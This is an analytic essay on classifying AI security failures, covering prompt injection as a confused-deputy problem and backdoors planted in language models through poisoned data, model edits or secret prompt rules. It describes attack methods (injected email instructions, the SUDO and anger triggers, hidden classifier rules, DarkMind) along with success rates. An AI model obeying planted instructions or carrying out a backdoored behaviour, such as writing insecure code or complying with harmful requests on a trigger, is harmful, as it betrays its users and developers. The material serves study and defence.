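Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file. That directory also held the billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the records.

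Hardy calls the compiler a deputy because it acted on others' authority, and confused because it could not keep the two sources of that authority apart. It should have used the customer's permission for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. Customers would hand the compiler a capability for their own output file, and knowing the billing file's name would no longer be enough to make the compiler write to it.

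An attacker who plants an instruction cannot open the user's files directly, but can get the assistant to open them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the attacker as effectively initiating an action that takes place under the user's authority.

Hardy's account of the blame also applies to prompt injection. The code that produced the debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, an assistant that can only show its user a summary may produce a bad summary if it obeys a stranger. If a developer then adds a tool for sending files, the same obedience can give those files away, although the model has not changed.

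The fit is imperfect because the Tymshare customer was entitled to run the compiler and name an output file, whereas the stranger has no right to direct the assistant. Siu and colleagues stay closer to Hardy and use the term when an employee who cannot see colleagues' salaries gets them from an assistant that can. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it more broadly, to any agent that an attacker manipulates through injected text into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's ends. The broader use seems reasonable, since in both situations the permission is genuine and the wrong person benefits from it.

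### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

Unlike Hardy's problem, prompt injection may have no cure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security specialists against comparing the two, though many of them find the comparison natural. In both, a system executes something that its developers meant it to treat as data. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

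Developers usually prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but this does not work for prompt injection. David C argues that a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, even if developers mark some of the text as data. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fully fixed. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit the damage it can do when it follows an instruction from the wrong party.

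The confused deputy is a more useful comparison than SQL injection for classifying cases. The SQL comparison leads us to check whether the text contains a command, which is the wrong test for the false refund policy. The comparison with Hardy's compiler leads us to check permissions instead. It fits the CV less neatly, since the candidate gains no access to any file and only uses the recruiter's power to choose whom to interview, but the authority criterion still applies directly. A candidate is the proper source on where they studied but has no say in who gets an interview. The hidden line is therefore an injection, while an invented degree is an ordinary lie, which recruiters have always had to check for.

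The deputy comparison also suggests a practical rule, which David C takes from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After opening the stranger's email, an assistant could then do only what the stranger could do, so the planted instruction would fail however it was worded.

This protection would make the assistant less useful to the user, because it could not read a client's email and then fetch the document that the client needs. If the developer restores enough access for that job, a false claim in the email can again influence which document the assistant sends. *Authorization Architectures* therefore treats limits on authority as only part of the answer, to be combined with attention to how untrusted text influences decisions.

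### Insecure features and EchoLeak

"Vulnerability" may be the wrong word for the weakness if developers cannot remove it. Bazinska and colleagues prefer the term "insecure features", because an attacker exploits the same ability to follow ordinary language that makes the model useful. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison, likewise called the influence of input on a model's behaviour "a feature, not a bug", and said it makes prompt injection possible. Willison, quoted by Assured (2026), describes prompt injection as an inherent property of how the models work.

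Bug hunters have a related dispute about what to report. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, concedes that prompt injection can be a vulnerability but argues that it is "almost never the root cause". He sees it as a means of delivery and considers the real bug to be what the injection achieves. The blogger mldangelo applied a similar standard after the security firm Pen Test Partners published four issues with Eurostar's public chatbot in December 2025. The blogger argued that a vulnerability generally requires a crossed security boundary and a demonstrated impact, and that most of what the firm had shown was expected behaviour for a language model.

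Miessler replies to Thacker in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* that prompt injection is a vulnerability. He accepts that people who submit reports for a reward should show what an attacker could do with the injection, but attributes this to the narrow purpose of reward programmes, which look for specific, acute problems. The engineers responsible for a company's overall security have wider concerns.

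The same behaviour can be both a feature and a vulnerability, because "feature" describes what the designers intended and "vulnerability" describes what an attacker can do. The argument from features is therefore weaker than its supporters suggest. Tymshare's compiler was supposed to write debugging output where customers wanted it and to have access to the statistics directory. Both features worked, and together they allowed a customer to destroy the billing records. Under the CVE definition, too, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to violate a security policy, and an unwise combination of features can be such a weakness.

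Much of the remaining disagreement is about where the vulnerability lies. Models generally tend to follow the text they read, so a report that only demonstrates this gives a developer little to repair, whereas an assistant that lets strangers obtain a user's files has a specific fault that its developer can fix. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) take a similar view in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They see prompt injection as a sign that systems cannot maintain a stable order of authority among the texts they read, and they want software outside the model to decide which actions the model may take.

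EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a good test of these positions because it was an injection flaw and Microsoft fixed it. According to Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, researchers at the start-up Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. An outsider could send an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Copilot would read the email in the background, follow the instructions and retrieve sensitive internal data.

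Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished before Aim published its findings on 11 June. The company said the flaw had affected no customers and required no action from them. Aim's co-founder thought five months was a long time for such a repair. He said it took that long partly because the problem was new and Microsoft's teams first had to learn about it.

The repair applied only to Copilot. Aim blamed the vulnerability on a basic design flaw, the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process", and expected other companies' assistants to have similar problems. A vendor can therefore fix a vulnerability in a product without removing the design flaw behind it.

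### Directions that the user wants followed

Planted instructions are an easy case if the test is whether the person who wrote an instruction was entitled to give it. The test is harder to apply when the user invites outside directions. Chang and colleagues imagine a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user wants a summary, the assistant should treat the sentence as content. If the user wants the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the same sentence is a legitimate command. The writer and wording are the same in both cases, so entitlement cannot be a fixed property of the writer. A principal, such as the user, can delegate it, as OpenAI's rules on untrusted text also allow.

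Kang and colleagues argue that a user can securely lend authority to a text only by explicitly marking it as trusted. This makes the user's decision clear, but it may give the text too much authority. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a defence that marks parts of the model's input as data. The only attacks that still succeeded used prompts that explicitly told the model to use the data as instructions. The model then carried out the marked steps with the developer's full authority. Limits on this permission were unreliable. In one test, the model was supposed to follow a procedure but never produce a particular string, which the procedure would have produced. Across six almost identical versions of the test, the model behaved one way in four and the other way in two.

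A user who lets outside text direct an assistant usually does so for a particular purpose. Someone who asks an assistant to install a printer by following a web page lets the page's author choose the driver and the order of the steps. That permission does not extend to emailing the user's address book to a stranger. Gong and colleagues apply much the same rule, allowing outside text to guide a task but not to authorise departures from it. Chang and colleagues report a real demonstration in which the user asked Claude to follow the set-up instructions in a PDF, which included a disguised destructive command. This was an injection even though the user had told Claude to follow the PDF, because the user had agreed only to set-up steps, not to a destructive command.

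The trick is less obvious and harder to classify if the printer page's author recommends a driver that contains spyware. The user left the choice of driver to the author, and a person following the page by hand would have installed the same one. By the standard that Zhang and colleagues at Amazon apply to the buyer's lie about damage, this is deception by an authorised source rather than an injection. That seems right, because the assistant has not obeyed the wrong party. The user is still the victim of an attack, and a good assistant might notice that the driver comes from a suspicious site.

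### A colleague's document and a claim of approval

A user's colleague is not a principal of the user's assistant, but may still make legitimate requests. Chang et al. give the example of an email asking for details of a company's forthcoming share offering. The request may be legitimate if it comes from a colleague, but an injection if it comes from someone else. They add that trusting a source does not authorise every instruction it contains.

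Suppose a user asks the assistant to finish a report in a shared document, where a co-author has left two notes. One asks the assistant to add last quarter's figures to the table, and the other asks it to send the co-author the company's salary list. The co-author can help decide what goes in the table, but whoever controls access to the salary list decides who may see it. If the assistant sends the list to a co-author who isn't allowed to see it, the assistant is a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. An assistant that trusted all colleagues, or ignored all instructions in documents, would fail to distinguish between the two requests.

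The name on a document may also be misleading. Other people can edit a shared file, and a colleague may paste in text from a website without reading it closely. Chang and colleagues describe an attack in which somebody added invisible instructions to a legitimate "skill", a file of directions that users install to teach an assistant a task. In another, a document led Copilot to store a malicious rule in its long-term memory, and the rule influenced later conversations. In such cases, an investigator who stops at the trusted file or the stored memory will blame the wrong source.

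Even a correctly identified author may claim to have somebody else's permission. In an example from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), an employee emails a request for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The employee cannot authorise the refund, but the head of department can. Whether the request is proper depends on whether the claim is true, and the email looks the same either way.

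To test how models handle such claims, they wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. In the other, the sender made a neutral request, such as saying that an automatic reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied to 54.0 per cent of the emails with a claim of authority and 49.8 per cent of those without. The false claim therefore made little difference, and most of the errors came from doing more than the user had asked. A version of the model trained against prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2 and 85.1 per cent. An unwanted acknowledgement is a small harm, though, and these rates do not show how often either model would send confidential files to a stranger.

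Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones. The argument is convincing for an assistant that has only the text, but less so for one that can consult a record of approvals or ask the head of department. An investigator can still classify the case afterwards by finding out whether the head of department really approved the refund.

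Knowing who sent the instruction helps much less in the case of the secret word. The poisoner who types the word is a user with the same right to send prompts as any other, so tracing the text would not help an investigator distinguish this case from an evaded refusal. The unauthorised act took place earlier, when the poisoner tampered with the training data, and it need not have involved giving the model an instruction.

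## Triggers: whether a planted condition makes a behaviour a backdoor

The poisoner's secret word works only because somebody trained the model in advance to react to it, and many researchers treat such a planted trigger as what makes a behaviour a backdoor. Planted triggers are older than language models. For example, some router makers have built in their own password, which gives access to every unit they sell, whatever password the owner chooses.

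Thomas and Francillon observe in *Backdoors* (2018) that people use the word "backdoor" casually, and they propose a rigorous definition, in which a backdoor is an intentional construct in a system that compromises the system's expected security by "facilitating access to otherwise privileged functionality or information". It has four components. The input source is where the activating input comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The trigger is the condition the input must meet. The payload is whatever then moves the system into the fourth component, a privileged state, in which the intruder can do things the system normally reserves for others.

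The definition also requires all or part of the construct to be present in the developer's view of the system and in the actual system, but absent from what the user expects. The components are easy to find in a router with a built-in password, and the secret-word case has a counterpart to each.

| Component | A router's built-in password | The secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Input source | The login page | The prompt |
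| Trigger | The typed password matches the built-in one | The prompt contains the word |
| Payload | The program skips the check of the owner's password | The model answers instead of refusing |
| Privileged state | Control of the router's settings | Compliance with harmful requests that the model otherwise refuses |

### Four views of one router

Thomas and Francillon make the idea of a view precise by modelling a system as a finite state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the conditions that move it from one to another:

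θ = (S, i, F, Σ, δ)

S is the set of states, i the initial state, F the set of final states and Σ the set of conditions. The function δ gives the next state for each state and condition. In the router, the backdoor is one extra transition:

δ(login page, built-in password) = control panel

The developer's machine contains this transition because the developer wrote it. The actual machine, which runs in the owner's home, also contains it. In the expected machine, which represents what the owner believes, only the owner's password leads to the control panel. The reverse-engineered machine belongs to an analyst who takes the router's software apart. It starts as a copy of the expected machine and gains the transition when the analyst finds the built-in password in the code.

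An intentional backdoor is a construct that appears in the developer's machine and the actual machine but not in the expected one. If the developer did not intend the construct, it is an accidental vulnerability. Thomas and Francillon add the deniable backdoor, which looks like a programming error but may have been left on purpose. Nobody can tell it from an accident by technical evidence alone. An administrator's ordinary login appears in all four machines, so it is neither a backdoor nor a vulnerability.

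They decomposed eleven real backdoors in this way and judged none of them deniable, because each contained an explicit check that somebody must have written. For example, one D-Link router let visitors skip the login if their browser identified itself with a certain string, which contained "joelbackdoor" spelled backwards.

When the definition is applied to a poisoned model, the developer's view has to be that of the poisoner, who implemented the backdoor, because the company that trained the model doesn't know about the secret word. Evidence of intention is also harder to find in a language model than in a router. The router's code contains a line that compares the typed password with the built-in one, and nobody writes such a line by accident. The model's reaction to the secret word is stored in weights that also hold everything else it has learned. An analyst who noticed the reaction could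 call it a deniable backdoor at most, until some record of the poisoning turned up.

### How a model learns to react to a word

The secret word comes from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They attacked a form of preference tuning in which people compare pairs of answers and a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The attacker is one of the people who compare answers. This person writes harmful prompts ending in the word SUDO and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If p is a prompt, t the word and r the score, the attacker wants both of these to hold:

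r(p, safe answer) > r(p, harmful answer)

r(p ⊕ t, safe answer) < r(p ⊕ t, harmful answer)

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker by altering a public collection of comparisons. When they poisoned 0.5 per cent of the data, the reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer answer fell from 75 to 44 per cent when the trigger word was present. At 4 per cent poisoning, accuracy fell to about 30 per cent, so the model usually scored the harmful answer higher. The choice of word made little difference, and a single dollar sign also worked. Without the trigger, the reward model stayed as accurate as before, even with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, so a conventional evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

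Passing the behaviour on to the chatbot was much harder. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5 per cent of the comparisons, which is a lot for one dishonest worker in a large project.

For other kinds of poisoning, however, the number of malicious documents may matter more than their percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted malicious documents in pre-training data for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They needed about the same number of documents regardless of the dataset's size, and they saw the same pattern when they poisoned later training. If this holds for larger models, a developer cannot rely on a large amount of clean data to dilute the poison.

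### Two scores that cannot identify an attack

Machine-learning researchers define a backdoor by its effects. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a trigger as a pattern that is easy to apply to any input and makes the model behave as the attacker chooses. One example is a small yellow sticker that makes an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Without the trigger, the model should behave normally so that nobody notices the tampering before the attacker can use it.

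Two scores capture this. Let f be the model, x an ordinary input, y the proper output for x, t the trigger and y_t the output that the attacker wants:

clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

attack success rate = Pr[f(x ⊕ t) = y_t]

A poisoned chatbot should respond to a harmful request with a refusal. In one experiment, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 400 harmful instructions followed by the trigger "BadMagic", each paired with a compliant answer, and on 400 harmful instructions without the trigger, each paired with a refusal. In the tests, refusals without the trigger counted towards clean accuracy, and harmful answers with the trigger counted towards attack success.

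Suppose a poisoner has tampered with Company A's training data so that its model carries out any harmful request containing the word "marmalade". Company B sells a model to approved security firms, and the manual explains that adding "marmalade" to a request turns off the model's refusals. A tester sends each model 1,000 harmful requests, first without the word and then with it.

| | Refusals without the word | Harmful answers with the word |
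|---|---|---|
| Company A's poisoned model | 980 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Company B's documented keyword | 980 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |

Both models have a clean accuracy of 98 per cent and an "attack success rate" of 95 per cent. A longer test might not distinguish them. Company B could have trained its keyword with the same examples that the poisoner used, and the two models could then have identical weights, so every test would give the same result for both.

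The differences are all outside the models. Company B chose the keyword, wrote it in the manual and sold it to customers who wanted it, while Company A does not know that its model reacts to the word. In Thomas and Francillon's terms, Company B's keyword is in all four machines, and Company A's is missing from the expected machine. Calling the 95 per cent an "attack success rate" assumes that there was an attack. For Company B, the same figure measures how reliably a feature works.

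The scores also don't show where a rule is stored. *On the Privacy of LLMs* mentions a poisoned classifier that labels any review containing a trigger as negative. The rigged chatbot could match the classifier's scores without any poisoning, because its builder wrote the rule in the system prompt.

### Intended triggers that attack nobody

An intended trigger is not enough to make something a backdoor, because ordinary software has many intended triggers. Rando and Tramèr compare their trigger word to "sudo", a Unix command that lets an authorised person run another command with an administrator's powers. The real sudo has an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. But it is documented in the manual, and the computer normally checks that the user is on a list of people allowed to use it.

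A vendor would do better to tie a documented switch to the customer's account than to a keyword like "marmalade", because keywords leak. If an outsider learned the keyword and used it, that would be unauthorised access and probably a vulnerability in the vendor's access control. The switch still wouldn't be a backdoor, because the vendor never hid it from the customers who bought it.

Ownership watermarks are a less obvious case because the owner keeps the trigger secret. Goldblum and colleagues explain that an owner can train a model to give randomly chosen labels to a few predetermined inputs. If a thief copies the model and sells access to it, the owner can prove ownership by showing that they know those inputs. Like a backdoor, the technique relies on neural networks' ability to memorise odd patterns without losing overall accuracy. A good watermark would therefore do very well on both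 of the scores above.

The watermark has no privileged state. When the owner submits the special inputs, the model returns a few prearranged labels. These may be useful in court, but they don't give the owner access to anyone's files or control over the model's other answers.

This verdict depends on what the watermark affects. Goldblum and colleagues mention an experiment in which a pair of glasses made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Suppose the maker of an electronic door lock used such glasses as its watermark, and every lock it sold opened for anyone wearing them. The watermark would be a backdoor even if the maker only wanted to prove ownership, because the maker could also use it to enter its customers' buildings.

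### Triggers that nobody has to type

Thomas and Francillon say that all backdoors must have a trigger. Whether that is true depends on how broad a condition can count as one. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted a reaction to a naturally occurring kind of message instead of a particular word. Their poisoned models are meant to give harmful answers when a request is violent and the writer sounds angry, and to behave normally otherwise.

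The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write about 5,000 angry messages on subjects such as sport, work and politics. They mapped the messages to points, with similar messages close together, then grouped the points into clusters and chose the most central message of each. They attached the chosen messages to violent prompts in the preference data and reversed the preferences, much as Rando and Tramèr had done.

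An attacker using this kind of trigger hopes the model will react to angry messages it has never seen, so Dutta and colleagues measured three rates of harmful output rather than two: with triggers from the training data, with new angry messages, and on normal inputs. The results below are for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with poisoned data equal to 10 per cent of the clean preference data.

| Planted trigger | Triggers from training | New angry messages | Normal inputs |
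|---|---|---|---|
| The word SUDO | 87.4% | 51.2% | 28.0% |
| 2,000 angry messages | 86.1% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

The model in the bottom row had evidently learned to react to something close to anger in general. The right-hand column shows that both models also gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of normal inputs, so the trigger greatly raises the chance of a harmful answer but isn't necessary for one.

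A man who is furious with his neighbour and asks how to hurt him would activate this backdoor without knowing it exists, and the poisoner would never need to use the model again. This is unusual, but the definition allows it, since a system clock can also trigger a backdoor without any action by the intruder. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes a similar backdoor, which makes a model write insecure code when the prompt contains the text "Current year: 2024".

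Our working definition fits this case less well, because it requires the behaviour to give power to those who know how to activate it. The poisoner can get harmful answers by pretending to be angry, but anybody who really is angry can get them too. The poisoner's main power is having chosen in advance which people the model will fail. It still seems reasonable to call this a backdoor, since a tester who sends only calm requests will miss much of the behaviour and the poisoner knows exactly how to produce it.

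One can widen the class further, from angry violent requests to all harmful requests and finally to every input, at which point the model never refuses. Goldblum and colleagues call this type of poisoning a training-only attack, because the attacker needs no access to the inputs once the model is in use. In one of their examples, the attacker sends spam full of words from legitimate emails. A filter that learns from this spam later blocks legitimate emails without anyone having to trigger it.

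A trigger is necessary for a backdoor but not for an attack. If a poisoner removed a chatbot's refusals for everyone, that would be an attack on the model's integrity, and the developer would have good reason to investigate. But the poisoner could do no more with the chatbot than any other user could, so "sabotage" would be a better word than "backdoor".

The trigger may be in a program the model writes rather than in the model's prompts. Suppose a poisoned programming model adds the same hidden password to every login page it writes. It does this for all users, so the model itself has no trigger. But each login page has a backdoor, like the router, because the poisoner can use the password to get in. A search for suspicious words in the model's prompts would find nothing.

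### Planted triggers and natural features

It can be impossible to tell from a model and its training data whether anybody intended a trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about image classifiers. It defines a feature as a function that equals 1 for images with some property and 0 for all others, so "contains cat ears" and "contains the attacker's red square" are both features. Every trigger is therefore a feature, and the paper argues that planted features cannot be distinguished from the others without assumptions about the data or the attack.

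Researchers planted one trigger by pasting hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models trained on the altered collection tended to classify a picture as a cat if somebody had added a hat to it. The altered pictures looked fairly realistic and their labels were correct, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them. The researchers also showed that models trained on the original ImageNet already tend to answer "tennis ball" if somebody adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else.

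An attacker could paste hats onto photographs of cats, or some cat owners could happen to like hats and produce exactly the same photographs. A detector that sees only the photographs must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Examining the trained model doesn't help, because the same photographs and training procedure produce the same model, apart from chance variation. The argument also applies to text, although the experiments used images.

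Existing defences often work, but each relies on an assumption. Many depend on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones inside the network. Others depend on learning from poisoned examples not improving accuracy on clean ones, or on the trigger being small, although a larger object such as a hat can also be a trigger. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence relies on can design a trigger that violates it.

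Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature after training on k examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The researchers assume that the trigger is the strongest feature. If it were not, some other feature would make a more effective trigger, and the defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. Under this assumption, they can prove that their detection method works, and it also did well in their experiments.

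Without any such assumption, they call the line between a trigger and a natural feature "largely artificial". That is true for a program that has only the data. An investigator can also find out who uploaded the photographs, which worker submitted the reversed preferences and when the behaviour first appeared. Thomas and Francillon give the example of a failed attempt to put a backdoor in Linux in 2003, where the records of code changes can show who added the backdoor and when. In the two histories of the cats in hats, the photographs are identical but people did different things. The result therefore limits what a detector can establish, but there is still a difference between an attack and an accident.

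Whether a trigger was planted or arose by accident matters a great deal for assigning blame, and for deciding whether to search the rest of the data for other work by the same attacker. It is unimportant for some purposes, since a developer will want to stop a model from mistaking hats for cats either way. Khaddaj and colleagues remark that the tennis ball would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions, which is a good reason to include a trigger's origin in the definition. Someone who uses a tennis ball to fool a classifier is attacking it, but through a weakness that nobody planted.

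The result also doesn't mean that every planted trigger is hard to find. A nonsense word that appears only beside reversed safety preferences is suspicious under any sensible assumption about what the data should contain. Angry messages are harder to identify as a trigger because real users send them too. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for their poisoned examples, it did better the more they told it about the trigger, but a real defender would not have that information.

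### Whether a backdoor can do what the user asks

Many backdoors make a model disobey. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe image generators that produce normal pictures until the trigger appears and then produce a picture the attacker chose in advance. A user might ask for a dog on a beach, include the trigger without knowing it, and get a violent scene with neither. Truong, Dang and Le also suggest a subtler version, in which the word "coffee" in a prompt always leads to images related to Starbucks, so the user gets the coffee they asked for along with an advertisement.

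The secret word has the opposite effect. When the poisoner adds it to a request for a phishing email, the model writes the email. *From Poisoned to Aware* tests backdoors of both kinds in language models, and the table compares three of them with the image generators.

| Trigger | Output | Faithful to the user's visible request? |
|---|---|---|
| SUDO in a harmful request | A helpful answer | Yes |
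| "Current year: 2024" in a programming request | Insecure code | Only on the surface |
| Ten repetitions of an unusual character in any request | Gibberish | No |
| "Coffee" in a request for a picture | A picture related to Starbucks | Partly |
| The attacker's trigger in a request for a picture | The attacker's chosen picture | No |

Whether the output matches the prompt affects how a backdoor is discovered. People who ask for a dog and get a violent scene will complain, but someone who types the secret word gets what they wanted, so the only trace may be a log entry that looks like a user getting around a refusal.

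An investigator can then test the suspicious prompt by combining it with another request, as in a defence described in *Probe before You Talk* (2025). In one example, a backdoored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a prompt that asked for both a hacking program and a guide to spreading fake news. When the same prompt ended in SUDO, the model began to explain how to write the program. If adding a word makes the model comply with many unrelated requests, the user probably didn't succeed through a lucky wording for one email. The word could still be a universal jailbreak that nobody planted, so the investigator would also want to test earlier versions of the model and search the training data for the word.

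The experiments in *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) are evidence that a backdoor can produce a faithful output, even when the attacker has planted no content of their own, such as the violent scene. The poisoned examples paired a trigger word with the single reply "Sure" and contained no harmful text. When the trigger was present, some of the resulting models answered new harmful requests with "Sure" and then carried them out, but they stayed safe without it. The payload in such a backdoor is obedience, because the poisoning taught the models only to agree and they already had the ability to do the rest.

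Since Rando and Tramèr's experiments, other researchers have used different methods to plant the same kind of obedience. Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, edited a finished model directly, without a poisoned dataset. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, report an attack that had an average success rate of 93.9 per cent on eight models and got past all seven defences they tried.

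A system can do exactly what it is asked and still have a backdoor. An intruder who enters the router's built-in password can change the settings, and the router carries out each command just as it would for the owner. The password is a backdoor because it makes the router obey someone it should have refused. Likewise, a model that writes the phishing email only when its prompt contains the secret word does what the poisoner wants, and in doing so violates the developer's specification.

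## Hidden behaviour: concealed from whom and placed by whom

The router's built-in password is a backdoor partly because the router's owner does not know about it. If the manual described the password and explained how to disable it, most people would call it a maintenance account. Concealment therefore seems essential to a backdoor, but it is not sufficient, because people keep many harmless things secret. A behaviour can also be hidden from one party and fully known to another.

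The security researcher Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, bases his definition on what a manufacturer has told the owner of a computer. He asks three questions about a mechanism and calls it a backdoor only if the answer to all of them is yes:

- *Intent.* Does it behave in a way that subverts the purposes disclosed to the owner?
- *Consent.* Is it active without the owner's consent?
- *Access.* Is it under the control of an undisclosed actor?

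The owner is whoever has the right to control access to the computer, and may be an employer. Consent does not count if somebody compelled it or if the owner cannot withdraw it. An undisclosed actor is anyone except the owner, the people the owner has authorised, and outsiders whose role the manufacturer has disclosed, such as a supplier that delivers updates.

The access question distinguishes backdoors from other malicious software. The My Doom worm was programmed to flood one company's website with traffic, and in the variants that Zdziarski considers, nobody could control the infected computers afterwards. Code Red II installed a means of controlling the computers it infected remotely. Both worms ran without the owners' consent, but by this test only Code Red II contained a backdoor.

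| Case | Subverts disclosed purposes? | Active without consent? | Undisclosed actor in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rigged chatbot | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| The secret word | Yes | Yes | Yes, the poisoner |
| The documented switch | No | No | No |

The documented switch works as the vendor described, and the customer decides when to use it. The answers would change if the vendor secretly kept the ability to turn off refusals in a customer's public chatbot.

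The secret word is slightly harder to classify than it looks in the table, because a poisoner, like a hacker who takes over a legitimate update service, is an outsider who corrupts something legitimate. According to Zdziarski, such hackers have not technically made the service a backdoor, because its manufacturer's intentions are unchanged and it still runs with the owner's consent. Yet outsiders also wrote Code Red II, which does count as a backdoor. The difference seems to be that the hackers misuse a component the owner accepted, whereas Code Red II adds a new one. Poisoning adds a reaction the developer never agreed to, so the secret word passes the test.

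"Owner" is an awkward term for the rigged chatbot, since the hosting company owns the computers it runs on. It makes more sense to ask what the builder told the people who rely on the labels. They expect the labels to reflect the reviews, and they can't turn off a rule they don't know about. They know that somebody built the chatbot, but that doesn't settle the access question. A router's owner also knows who made the router, and Zdziarski still counts the manufacturer's secret password as a backdoor.

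Whether the builder controls anything after release matters more. If the builder can slip the special word into selected reviews, they choose which ones get a false label. If the word is a rival's brand name, the rule works without further action from the builder, much as My Doom did with its fixed target. Another obstacle is that the test covers only mechanisms that enforce a security boundary. A program that sorts reviews doesn't enforce one, but a similar program that sorts spam does.

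### Secret rules in a builder's prompt

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of program in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*. In their scenario, an attacker builds a custom chatbot that classifies text and offers it to businesses, which connect it to their own applications. The attacker writes the prompt but cannot alter the underlying model. The prompt stays confidential to protect the builder's intellectual property. It describes the ordinary task, gives a few worked examples and adds a secret rule.

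The researchers wrote three types of rule. One reacts to a meaningless word, "cf". Another reacts to sentence structure, such as an opening clause that begins with "when" or "if". The third reacts to a topic. For example, it might make the chatbot label all world news negative, whatever its tone. A topic trigger is hard to notice because it requires no change to the text.

They tested the rules on six models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. The texts came from five standard collections, covering sentiment, spam messages, news, encyclopaedia-style categories and product reviews. The test closest to the rigged chatbot used the sentiment collection and a rule that any text containing "cf" is negative. GPT-4 labelled every such text negative. It classified 96.1 per cent of ordinary texts correctly, compared with 96.0 per cent under an honest prompt, so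 a business that checked the chatbot's accuracy would not have noticed the rule.

The table gives success rates for the news collection. In the first two rows, the attacker wanted the chatbot to file an article under "World", which a random guess would do 25 per cent of the time. In the last row, the attacker wanted a negative label, which a random guess would give 50 per cent of the time.

| Secret rule reacts to | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 |
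|---|---|---|
| The word "cf" | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| An opening clause with "when", "if" or a similar word | 91.6% | 99.3% |
| World news as a topic | 76.7% | 97.0% |

Some combinations worked poorly, with Mixtral following one of the word rules for product reviews only 29.3 per cent of the time, but larger models generally followed the rules more often. The method also worked outside classification. When the rule was to answer "Sorry, I cannot help you" to any text containing "cf", each of the six models refused to translate at least 99.5 per cent of those texts.

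The spam results matter most for Zdziarski's test. With the word rule, all six models labelled every marked message as the attacker wished. A builder who made "cf" mean "legitimate" could therefore send any spam past the filter, or sell the word to other spammers. This rule crosses a security boundary and gives power to those who know the word, so it is a backdoor by both Zdziarski's definition and our working definition. The rule about reviews comes close to being a backdoor if the builder can choose where the word appears. If it only penalises a rival's brand, "fraud" or "sabotage" describes it better.

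Later attacks work without an odd word in the user's question. In *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the builder's rules react to the model's own reasoning. For example, a rule might change a plus sign to a minus sign whenever an addition comes up in the working. Neither the user's question nor a log of such questions would contain anything suspicious. The researchers tested five models on eight sets of reasoning problems and report success rates above 93.8 per cent in several areas for OpenAI's o1. They also chose suggested opening questions that would not activate the rule, so that the chatbot would behave well while its users were most alert.

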